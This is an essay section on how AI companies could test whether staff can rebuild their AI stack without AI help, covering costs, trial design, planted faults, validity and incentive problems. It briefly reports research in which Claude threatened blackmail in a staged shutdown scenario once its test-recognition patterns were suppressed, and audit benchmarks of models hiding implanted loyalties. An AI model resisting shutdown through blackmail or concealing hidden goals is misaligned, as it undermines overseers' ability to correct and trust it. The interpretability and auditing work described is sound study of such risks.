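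Building a small model end to end would expose those problems, because the team would have to filter the text, make a tokeniser, train the model, evaluate it and serve it to users. But the team would not face the constant hardware failures of a large training run. It could also rely on published methods, as Karpathy did with GPT-2, so the organisers should ask for a small version of the company's own system, including its data rules and training methods.

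The company needs both kinds of test. It could use the small model to check whether the parts fit together, and single components to compare teams and test skills that matter only at large scale. To test a team's restart software, organisers could switch off machines at random while it is running.

The organisers could choose components the way Bodkin and colleagues choose work to audit, picking some at random and others because few people seem to have examined them closely. Their study of open-source AI projects found that, between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. A lack of discussion may mean that nobody understands a component, though comments may also have become less necessary.

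### What a small model would cost

Suppose the team has to train a model with one billion parameters, or weights, on 20 billion tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights:

6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

If a GPU manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the training takes:

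1.2 × 10²⁰ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 300,000 seconds ≈ 83 GPU-hours

Eight GPUs could finish this in a little over ten hours. Six engineers working 40 hours a week for four weeks would spend much longer:

6 × 4 × 40 = 960 hours

If a GPU-hour costs $3 and an engineer's hour costs $150, one training run costs about $250 and the engineers' time costs $144,000. Fifty training runs would cost about $12,500. The organisers should let the team use plenty of computing, because rationing it would save little and would discourage people from learning by trial and error.

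Preparing and judging the test would add to its cost, possibly a great deal. In the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose, auditors would work almost seven hours for every hour staff spend on the audits.

### Who takes part

If the company wants to know what its staff in general can do, it should draw names by lot, as the Navy did for its ship-handling checks, from everyone who might have to repair the stack. Volunteers would be keen and easier to schedule, but people who expect to do well are more likely to volunteer.

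The organisers could draw participants separately from staff who joined before AI began writing most of the code and staff who joined later. Six people are far too few to compare the two groups reliably, but over several tests the company might learn whether its newer staff ever acquired the skills.

The leading expert on any component should stay off the team and help run the test. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) points out that fallback procedures have to work when the person best able to help is busy elsewhere. The organisers should also record the number of people whom managers excused and the reasons. Otherwise, a team meant to be chosen by lottery could gradually come to consist of whoever is easiest to spare.

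Staff need to know the dates well ahead so that colleagues can cover their work. They should not learn which component they have to rebuild until the first morning, so that they cannot study it or ask an AI to explain it beforehand.

### Which materials to allow

A team with the complete source code could pass the test by running scripts that nobody understood, as users of the Guix bootstrap can. If the team had no records, it would have to redesign the component, and the test would measure general ability more than knowledge of the company's system.

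A useful compromise is to give the team the design documents, specifications, logbooks from earlier training runs and some sample inputs and outputs, but not the component's code. The team could also use programming manuals, research papers and general-purpose software libraries, because these would still exist if the company lost its AI. It could not use ready-made programs for the assigned task.

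The organisers should copy the records without tidying them first. If a document is missing or five years out of date, the company needs to find that out.

AI may have written many of these documents. The team should be allowed to read them, since they would also survive an outage, but the organisers should mark the ones AI wrote. A team that succeeds by following a clear explanation written by AI has shown that it can work without further help from AI, but it may still know little that isn't in the document.

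### How to keep AI out

The simplest way to keep AI assistance out of the test is to give the team separate computers on a network with no internet connection, along with a saved library that it can search by keyword. Switching off the chatbot is not enough, because AI also completes code in editors, reviews changes and writes the summaries at the top of search results.

If the team had internet access during the test, the organisers could not easily remove AI-generated answers from its search results. There is still a reasonable case for allowing access, because engineers who lost only their AI tools could search the web, which makes an isolated test harder than the real emergency. Instead of leaving the internet on, the organisers could appoint a librarian who fetches a particular web page when the team asks for it in writing, and who checks that it doesn't contain an answer generated on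 request.

The stack may also contain AI, such as a model that marks answers. For the small model, the organisers can avoid needing an AI marker by using questions with fixed answers. If a component cannot work without an AI judge, they should supply a frozen copy of the judge that can only mark answers.

Over four weeks, participants will go home to their own phones and computers, and the organisers cannot police whether they use AI there. But the organisers can promise not to punish anyone who reports a lapse, and can question participants about their code during the test. Someone who copied a solution from a chatbot will probably struggle to explain why it works or change it on the spot.

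### How to ask for help

As at Livermore, the team should put its requests in writing, and the experts should answer only what it asks. The log of requests then shows where the team depended on somebody else.

The Livermore method also wasted time and embarrassed people. To avoid this, team members should talk freely among themselves, and a contact with no influence over anyone's career should pass their requests to the experts without saying who made them. The experts should reply within a few hours, and the organisers can subtract the waiting time when they compare teams.

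The number of requests means little without their content. A request for a password or a missing file shows a gap in the records. A request for someone to carry out a calculation shows a shortage of labour. If the team asks why its model has stopped improving, it lacks an explanation that perhaps only the expert can give.

A team that gets stuck on the first step would reveal nothing about the later ones. After two days without progress, the team should be able to request a full solution to that step and carry on. The step would go in the log as failed.

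### What counts as success, and who decides

The organisers have to set the standard and the deadline in advance. Frank reports that the designers at Livermore decided for themselves when their work was finished, and that it overran.

A rebuilt model will never be identical to the original, so the organisers need to know how much difference is normal. They could train the original version five times with different random starting points, which would take only about 415 GPU-hours. Suppose its average error on a set of unseen text is 2.80, with a standard deviation of 0.01. They might then accept a rebuilt model whose error is no more than three standard deviations higher:

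2.80 + 3 × 0.01 = 2.83

The test's designers should measure error per character rather than per token, because a rebuilt tokeniser may split the same text into a different number of tokens. The rebuild team must not see the test text. The model should also pass separate tests of different abilities, because an average can hide a serious weakness in one of them.

A single pass-or-fail result would waste much of the information from a month's work. The organisers could also set a milestone for each stage, such as producing a filtered dataset, completing a short training run, recovering from a machine failure and answering 1,000 users' questions.

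Software can calculate the scores, but people have to decide whether the team followed the rules and whether any help it received was too generous. Managers of the tested group have an interest in its passing. Outside judges are more independent, but they need time to learn the system and may hesitate to fail a company that pays them or controls their access.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest that a review board supervise the auditors and hear appeals. In their proposed pilot, two auditors would grade each group separately before comparing results, with a target of at least 90% agreement. A rebuild test could use the same check, because if two judges often disagree about the same log, the rules are probably unclear.

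### Comparing three conditions

Organisers cannot tell from one team's result how much the lack of AI hurt its performance, because the team might have struggled with AI too. They can estimate the effect by having teams work under three conditions: with records and AI, with records only, and with neither. Teams in all three conditions can use the same manuals and general software. For the condition with AI, the organisers run a model inside the isolated network.

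Suppose three teams each rebuild three components, one after another. The organisers rotate the conditions so that each team and each component meets each condition once:

| | Data filter | Restart software | Evaluation tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | Records and AI | Records only | Neither |
| Team 2 | Records only | Neither | Records and AI |
| Team 3 | Neither | Records and AI | Records only |

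If Team 1 is unusually good, it improves the results for all three conditions equally, and an unusually hard component lowers the results for all three equally. All the teams work on the same component at the same time, so nobody can pass on a solution to a team that has yet to start.

Suppose the teams take an average of 20 hours with records and AI, 50 hours with records only, and 90 hours with neither. Losing AI then adds about 30 hours if the records survive, and losing the records as well adds another 40. The trial cannot show whether AI could make up for missing records, because no team has AI without records.

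Nine runs give only a rough estimate. Some of the variation between them will come from luck, such as a bug that one team happens to notice early. To estimate its size, the organisers must first allow for the overall average and the differences between teams, components and conditions, which leaves very little information:

9 − 1 − 2 − 2 − 2 = 2 degrees of freedom

If the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 10 hours, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two conditions is:

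4.30 × 10 × √(2 ÷ 3) ≈ 35 hours

The number of hours added by losing AI, estimated at 30, could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 65. The calculation also assumes that losing AI adds about the same number of hours to every component, and nine runs are too few to check this.

The rotation has another weakness. After the first round, any team working from records alone has just finished working with AI, so it might do badly because it is still adjusting. Three more teams could take the conditions in the opposite order to balance this effect. With 18 runs, the margin of error would also fall to about 13 hours if the variation stayed the same.

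On these figures, the nine runs would take 960 hours of staff time with two engineers per team, the same as rebuilding the small model. The six-team version would take twice that. The company could also run AI alone on the same components. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that this adds very little cost once the human results exist.

If a team runs out of time, the organisers should report its result as "more than 120 hours", or whatever the limit was. Treating the limit as the finishing time would make the hardest condition look easier than it is.

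### What to measure besides completion

The simplest extra measure is the time ratio. In the example, teams with records take 50 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a ratio of 2.5. Ratios are easier to compare across components than differences in hours, and they give managers some idea of how long a repair might take during an outage.

The organisers can also ask the team to write down, before each training run, the result it expects and a range it is 80% sure will contain the actual result. About 32 of 40 such ranges should contain the actual result. If only 20 do, the team is overconfident, as Livermore's reviewers thought the bomb designers were.

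Planted faults test whether people can diagnose a system, not only build one. The organisers might put exam questions into the training data, so that the model scores well by memorising the answers, or make the training code shrink its adjustments to the weights too early. Diagnosis should be measured separately because, in the Anthropic trial of engineers learning a new code library, those who used AI fell furthest behind on debugging, according to Osmani's *comprehension debt*.

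Planted faults can also help to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a team finds six of ten planted faults and 12 faults that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the total number of real faults is about:

12 ÷ 0.6 = 20

About eight faults would therefore remain. The true number is probably higher, because faults that organisers invent tend to be more obvious than those that have survived in a working system.

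The organisers should tell the team that the materials may contain planted faults, but not how many. The warning makes people more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work, but without it, a team that discovered the deception might stop trusting the organisers and refuse to take part again.

The judges should also remove, without telling the team, one input that the records do not mention, to imitate the impurity in Fogbank. In an AI stack, this input could be a list of websites that the data filter always keeps, stored on an undocumented old server. The team would follow the instructions correctly and get a worse model. The judges would record whether the team noticed, how long it took to find the cause, and whether it could replace the missing input.

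To find a suitable input to remove, the organisers can set up a clean computer using only the records and see what goes wrong. They may discover several hidden dependencies this way before the test begins. They then have to train the original model with and without the chosen input to make sure that removing it has a visible effect. Any hidden dependencies that the company needs in an emergency should go into the records after the test.

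### Security and confidentiality

The team should work on separate machines, away from the live system. *AI Integrity* (2026) similarly proposes that exercises in which experts try to sabotage AI training use copies of the training pipeline on isolated clusters, because an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. It concedes that these copies may not be realistic enough. A rebuild test has the same weakness, because a copy will not have every peculiarity of a cluster that thousands of people use each day.

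Planted faults must never reach the live system, so two organisers should keep a complete list of them and nobody should copy code out of the test. The records are also a risk, because a complete set of instructions for a company's AI stack would be valuable to a thief. The team should receive only the records for its own task and no current model weights, and the organisers should wipe the machines at the end.

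Outside judges will see some trade secrets. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have already committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, although neither commitment includes testing what staff understand. A company still reluctant to reveal its secrets could start with a component it no longer uses, but staff may remember an old component better or worse than the current one.

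The company can publish the rules, the time ratios, the number of help requests and the share of planted faults found without revealing how it trains its models. It should commit to doing so before the test, because otherwise it could choose to publish only good results. It should give the outside judges the names of components that nobody could rebuild, but it has a better reason to withhold these from the public, since an attacker would learn where sabotage would do the most lasting damage.

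### How often to repeat it

The company could reasonably start by rebuilding one component every three months and a small model once a year, with an extra test when many experts leave or AI takes over a new part of the work. The three-condition comparison takes more staff time, so the company might repeat it only every two years.

*Human Resilience in the AI Era* recommends tracking people's performance with and without AI over time. If they produce more with AI while their unaided performance gets worse, the organisation is losing its fallback. To detect this trend, the company would need to keep the test's rules and scoring the same each year, but give each team a component its members have not rebuilt before.

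The company should repeat a failed test after it has trained people or corrected the records. The second test should use newly drawn staff, because the first team will have learned a lot from failing.

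## Would passing such a test show that people understand the system?

A team that passes an unassisted rebuild test has shown that it can make one component, or one small model, under the rules of the test. Managers and regulators will want to conclude more broadly that the company's staff understand the system they run. A pass supports that conclusion only if the work required real understanding, specifically of this company's system.

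### What a pass is supposed to prove

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity roughly as the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Suppose a school tests arithmetic with long word problems. A pupil who has just started learning English may do badly even though she can add and divide well, because the test is measuring her reading instead of her arithmetic.

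A test of understanding needs a definition of the term, and Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) gives a useful one. Programmers who understand a program can explain how each part relates to the real-world activity it supports, justify why that part is the way it is, and respond sensibly to requests for the program to do something new.

A rebuild tests these abilities only indirectly. Naur describes a group that wanted to extend another group's compiler. It had the annotated source, long written discussions of the design, and the original programmers' advice, but several of its proposals ignored features the compiler already had and would have ruined its structure with patches. The original programmers spotted the problems immediately and suggested simple alternatives. Naur points out that good and bad changes can both produce correct behaviour, so organisers who score only the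 finished program may not be able to tell them apart. They could add a short exercise in which the team reviews ten proposed changes to the company's live component and explains which ones it would reject.

The rebuild also creates some of the understanding it tests. Engineers who spend four weeks on a data filter will know a lot about it by the end, even if they knew nothing at the start. This hardly matters to a company preparing for an outage, because its staff would also learn during a real one. But if a company wants to know whether anyone understands the system today, the organisers should question the team before the rebuild starts. The team will also understand its own version best, and Naur expected a new team's theory of a program to differ from the original one.

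*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks from 1955. Scores on a test should agree with scores on other tests of the same trait (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from scores on tests of different traits (discriminant validity). If rebuilding reflects an understanding of the company's stack, people who rebuild it well should also be good at diagnosing real faults in it. They should also be clearly better at rebuilding it than equally skilled people who have never seen it.

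The company could check this by giving the same task and records to experienced engineers in their first week there. If established staff take 50 hours and the newcomers take 55, most of the result probably comes from general skill and good records.

### Passing without understanding

Withholding the source code stops a team from passing by running old scripts, but a team can still pass without understanding the system by following a very detailed specification. The judges' removal of a hidden input is a better safeguard, because the records do not explain what to do when the correct steps give a bad result. A team might still find the missing input by trial and error.

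An engineer with general expertise can build a different system that does the same job. For example, someone who has built data filters at two other companies may write a good one without learning why this company's filter keeps certain pages. Requiring engineers to follow the company's own data rules makes this harder, and the comparison with newcomers shows how much general expertise contributes, but an engineer can still apply a rule without knowing the reason for it.

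Staff may also remember a solution from an earlier test. Keeping the component secret until the first morning helps only until the company runs out of new components, which would take five years if the stack had 20 suitable ones and the company tested four a year. The judges can then change the task, for example by asking for restart software that also survives the loss of a network link. Someone who has memorised the old solution will have to work out what to alter, although a small change may not require much understanding.

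### Failing despite understanding

A team can also understand a component well and fail for other reasons:

| What the team lacks | What the organisers can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Base the deadline on how long the original work took | The company may have no record of this |
| Hands | Supply people for routine work and log each request | The team has to spend time explaining the work |
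| Tools | Provide the usual editors and libraries without their AI features | Staff may be slow with unfamiliar settings |
| Typing practice | Allow a few unscored days on another task | This may not be enough after months without writing code |

These failures are misleading only if the company wants to measure understanding. In an outage, engineers who fully understand the system but need a month to get back into practice will still delay the recovery by a month.

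The value of a result depends on how often both kinds of error occur. Suppose 60% of teams understand their component, 80% of those teams pass, and 30% of the others pass too. The probability that a passing team understands its component is:

(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 80%

If stricter rules reduced the second pass rate from 30% to 10%, this would rise to about 92%. But a quarter of the teams that failed would still understand their component.

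### Making a model and knowing what it has learned

Even a perfect result on a rebuild test would show only that people understand how to make a model. They might still not know what the trained model has learned or why it acts as it does. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. The training code tells the computer how to reduce the model's errors, but it doesn't contain the model's knowledge of subjects such as spiders or France.

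GPT-2 shows how large the gap between rebuilding a system and understanding it can be. Karpathy reproduced the model in a day in 2024, but in October 2026 researchers were still debating what its neurons, the small units that make up the network, respond to. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports on an essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire. In 2023 he managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the GPT-2 XL version. After using newer AI tools, he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

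The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is whether his interpretations are complete. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned that a neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute to something quite different when combined with others. Current models are also far larger than GPT-2 XL.

Researchers can already trace some of what a current model does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) identifies patterns of internal activity that each make Claude more likely to say a particular word later. When Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. This is good evidence that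 Claude was using the pattern to reach its answer.

Nobody at Anthropic designed this arrangement. It emerged during training, so an engineer could have written all the training code without knowing about it.

The method also revealed a problem with one of Anthropic's tests. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never threatened blackmail, but the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The scenario had therefore partly measured whether the model recognised a test, a failure of construct validity.

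Anthropic acknowledges that the patterns account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity and that the method can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. The researchers also do not know what determines which concepts become active. Anthropic says Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described near-complete reverse-engineering of a model as far out of reach. It recommended more limited tests of understanding, such as finding a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model, or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. An AI company could give its staff tests like these alongside the rebuild.

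*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a trial of the hidden-goal test in which several teams found the goal. They relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. This suggests that knowing how a model was made can help people discover what it has learned. An engineer who can rebuild the data pipeline has a better idea where to look when the model behaves strangely.

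People may need AI for this work too. *AuditBench* (2026) presents 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that they do not disclose when asked. An AI investigator was best at uncovering these behaviours when its tools examined the models' answers rather than their internal workings. Cammarata also used AI to interpret neurons. A company that tested its staff without AI would probably find that they understood its trained models much less well than its published research suggests.

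A rebuilt model may not work the same way as the original. Barez and colleagues note that two networks can give the same output while using different internal algorithms. They are discussing the simplified models that researchers study in place of real ones, but the point also applies to a rebuilt model whose error rate matches the original's.

A company that passes a rebuild test should therefore claim only that its staff know how to make the model.

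### The comparison with compilers

Some would object that unassisted ability is the wrong thing to test, because nobody asks engineers to work without compilers. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* observes that very few programmers now need to know assembly language. Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, sees AI as the next step in the same direction, since it lets people describe what they want in ordinary language. When critics object that AI is unpredictable, he replies that engineering has always combined unreliable parts.

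The objection is right about some skills, and making engineers practise everything AI can do would waste their time. But a compiler's job is much more precise than a language model's. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) argues that a compiler has to preserve the meaning of the programmer's code, while a language model doesn't guarantee this.

Vando argues in *Nondeterminism's not the problem* that an AI that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would still need checking, because a prompt has no defined meaning. Java has an 892-page specification, so a programmer can look up what a statement should do and decide whether the compiler is wrong. But no specification can settle whether "make the training run recover faster" allowed the AI to skip a check on the saved weights.

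People can also check compilers by comparing their output bit for bit, and some people still understand how compilers work. *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* (Eline, 2026) describes reliable compilers as products of a software community, not just pieces of code. If AI is like a compiler, a company may not need every engineer to be able to rebuild its stack, but it still needs some who can.

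Unassisted ability also matters because people have to detect errors in AI's work. Tomassetti, in *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler*, describes writing 20 lines of instructions and getting 5,000 lines of code, more than a person can responsibly review at the speed AI produces it. Automatic tests help, but the bad patches in Naur's example might have passed them. An AI reviewer can help too, although it may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code.

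However, people can notice errors in work they could not have produced. An editor may spot a contradiction in a novel she could never have written. A company mainly concerned about oversight should therefore plant errors in AI-written changes and count how many its reviewers catch with and without their usual tools. If the same people also took the rebuild test, the company could learn whether skill at rebuilding predicts skill at catching errors. If it does not, the rebuild test is mainly useful for planning for outages.

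### When the score becomes a target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. The US Air Force had this problem with its tests for nuclear missile launch officers. In January 2014 it revealed that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers. The pass mark was 90%, but Northern Public Radio (2014) reports that officers there felt they had to score 100% because the Air Force used the test as the sole basis for promotion.

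After investigators implicated the first 34 officers, the head of US Strategic Command ordered the whole missile force to retake the test. Of the 472 officers who retook it, 95.6% passed, in line with earlier averages, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. The old results were therefore probably a fair guide to who met the minimum standard, but not to who was best. The retest is not conclusive, because officers may have studied especially hard for it.

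The Air Force eventually found that 79 officers were involved. According to Exchange Monitor's *ICBM Force Leaders Removed from Command in Cheating Scandal*, a general named Wilson said none of them had needed the answers to pass. Investigators found that leaders had demanded high scores while tacitly condoning improper help (Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*).

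The Air Force kept the 90% pass mark but stopped recording individual scores, and it put more emphasis on training and field evaluations.

An AI company would face similar pressure if bonuses or permission to release a model depended on its rebuild score. Bodkin and colleagues' proposal to pause releases after a failed audit would create a strong incentive to pass. The company might choose easy components or keep a squad that practises rebuilding all year. The squad would be useful in an outage, but its score would be weak evidence about the rest of the staff. It would do more good to prepare by correcting the records or simplifying the stack so that more people could rebuild it.

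The company could keep detailed results for each team but not for individuals, whereas the Air Force chose to record only a pass or a fail. A regulator could require the company to hold the test and let outsiders draw the participants and components, without setting a pass mark. The company could then fail every year without breaking the rules, so the regulator might penalize it only for not fixing weaknesses that an earlier test had exposed.
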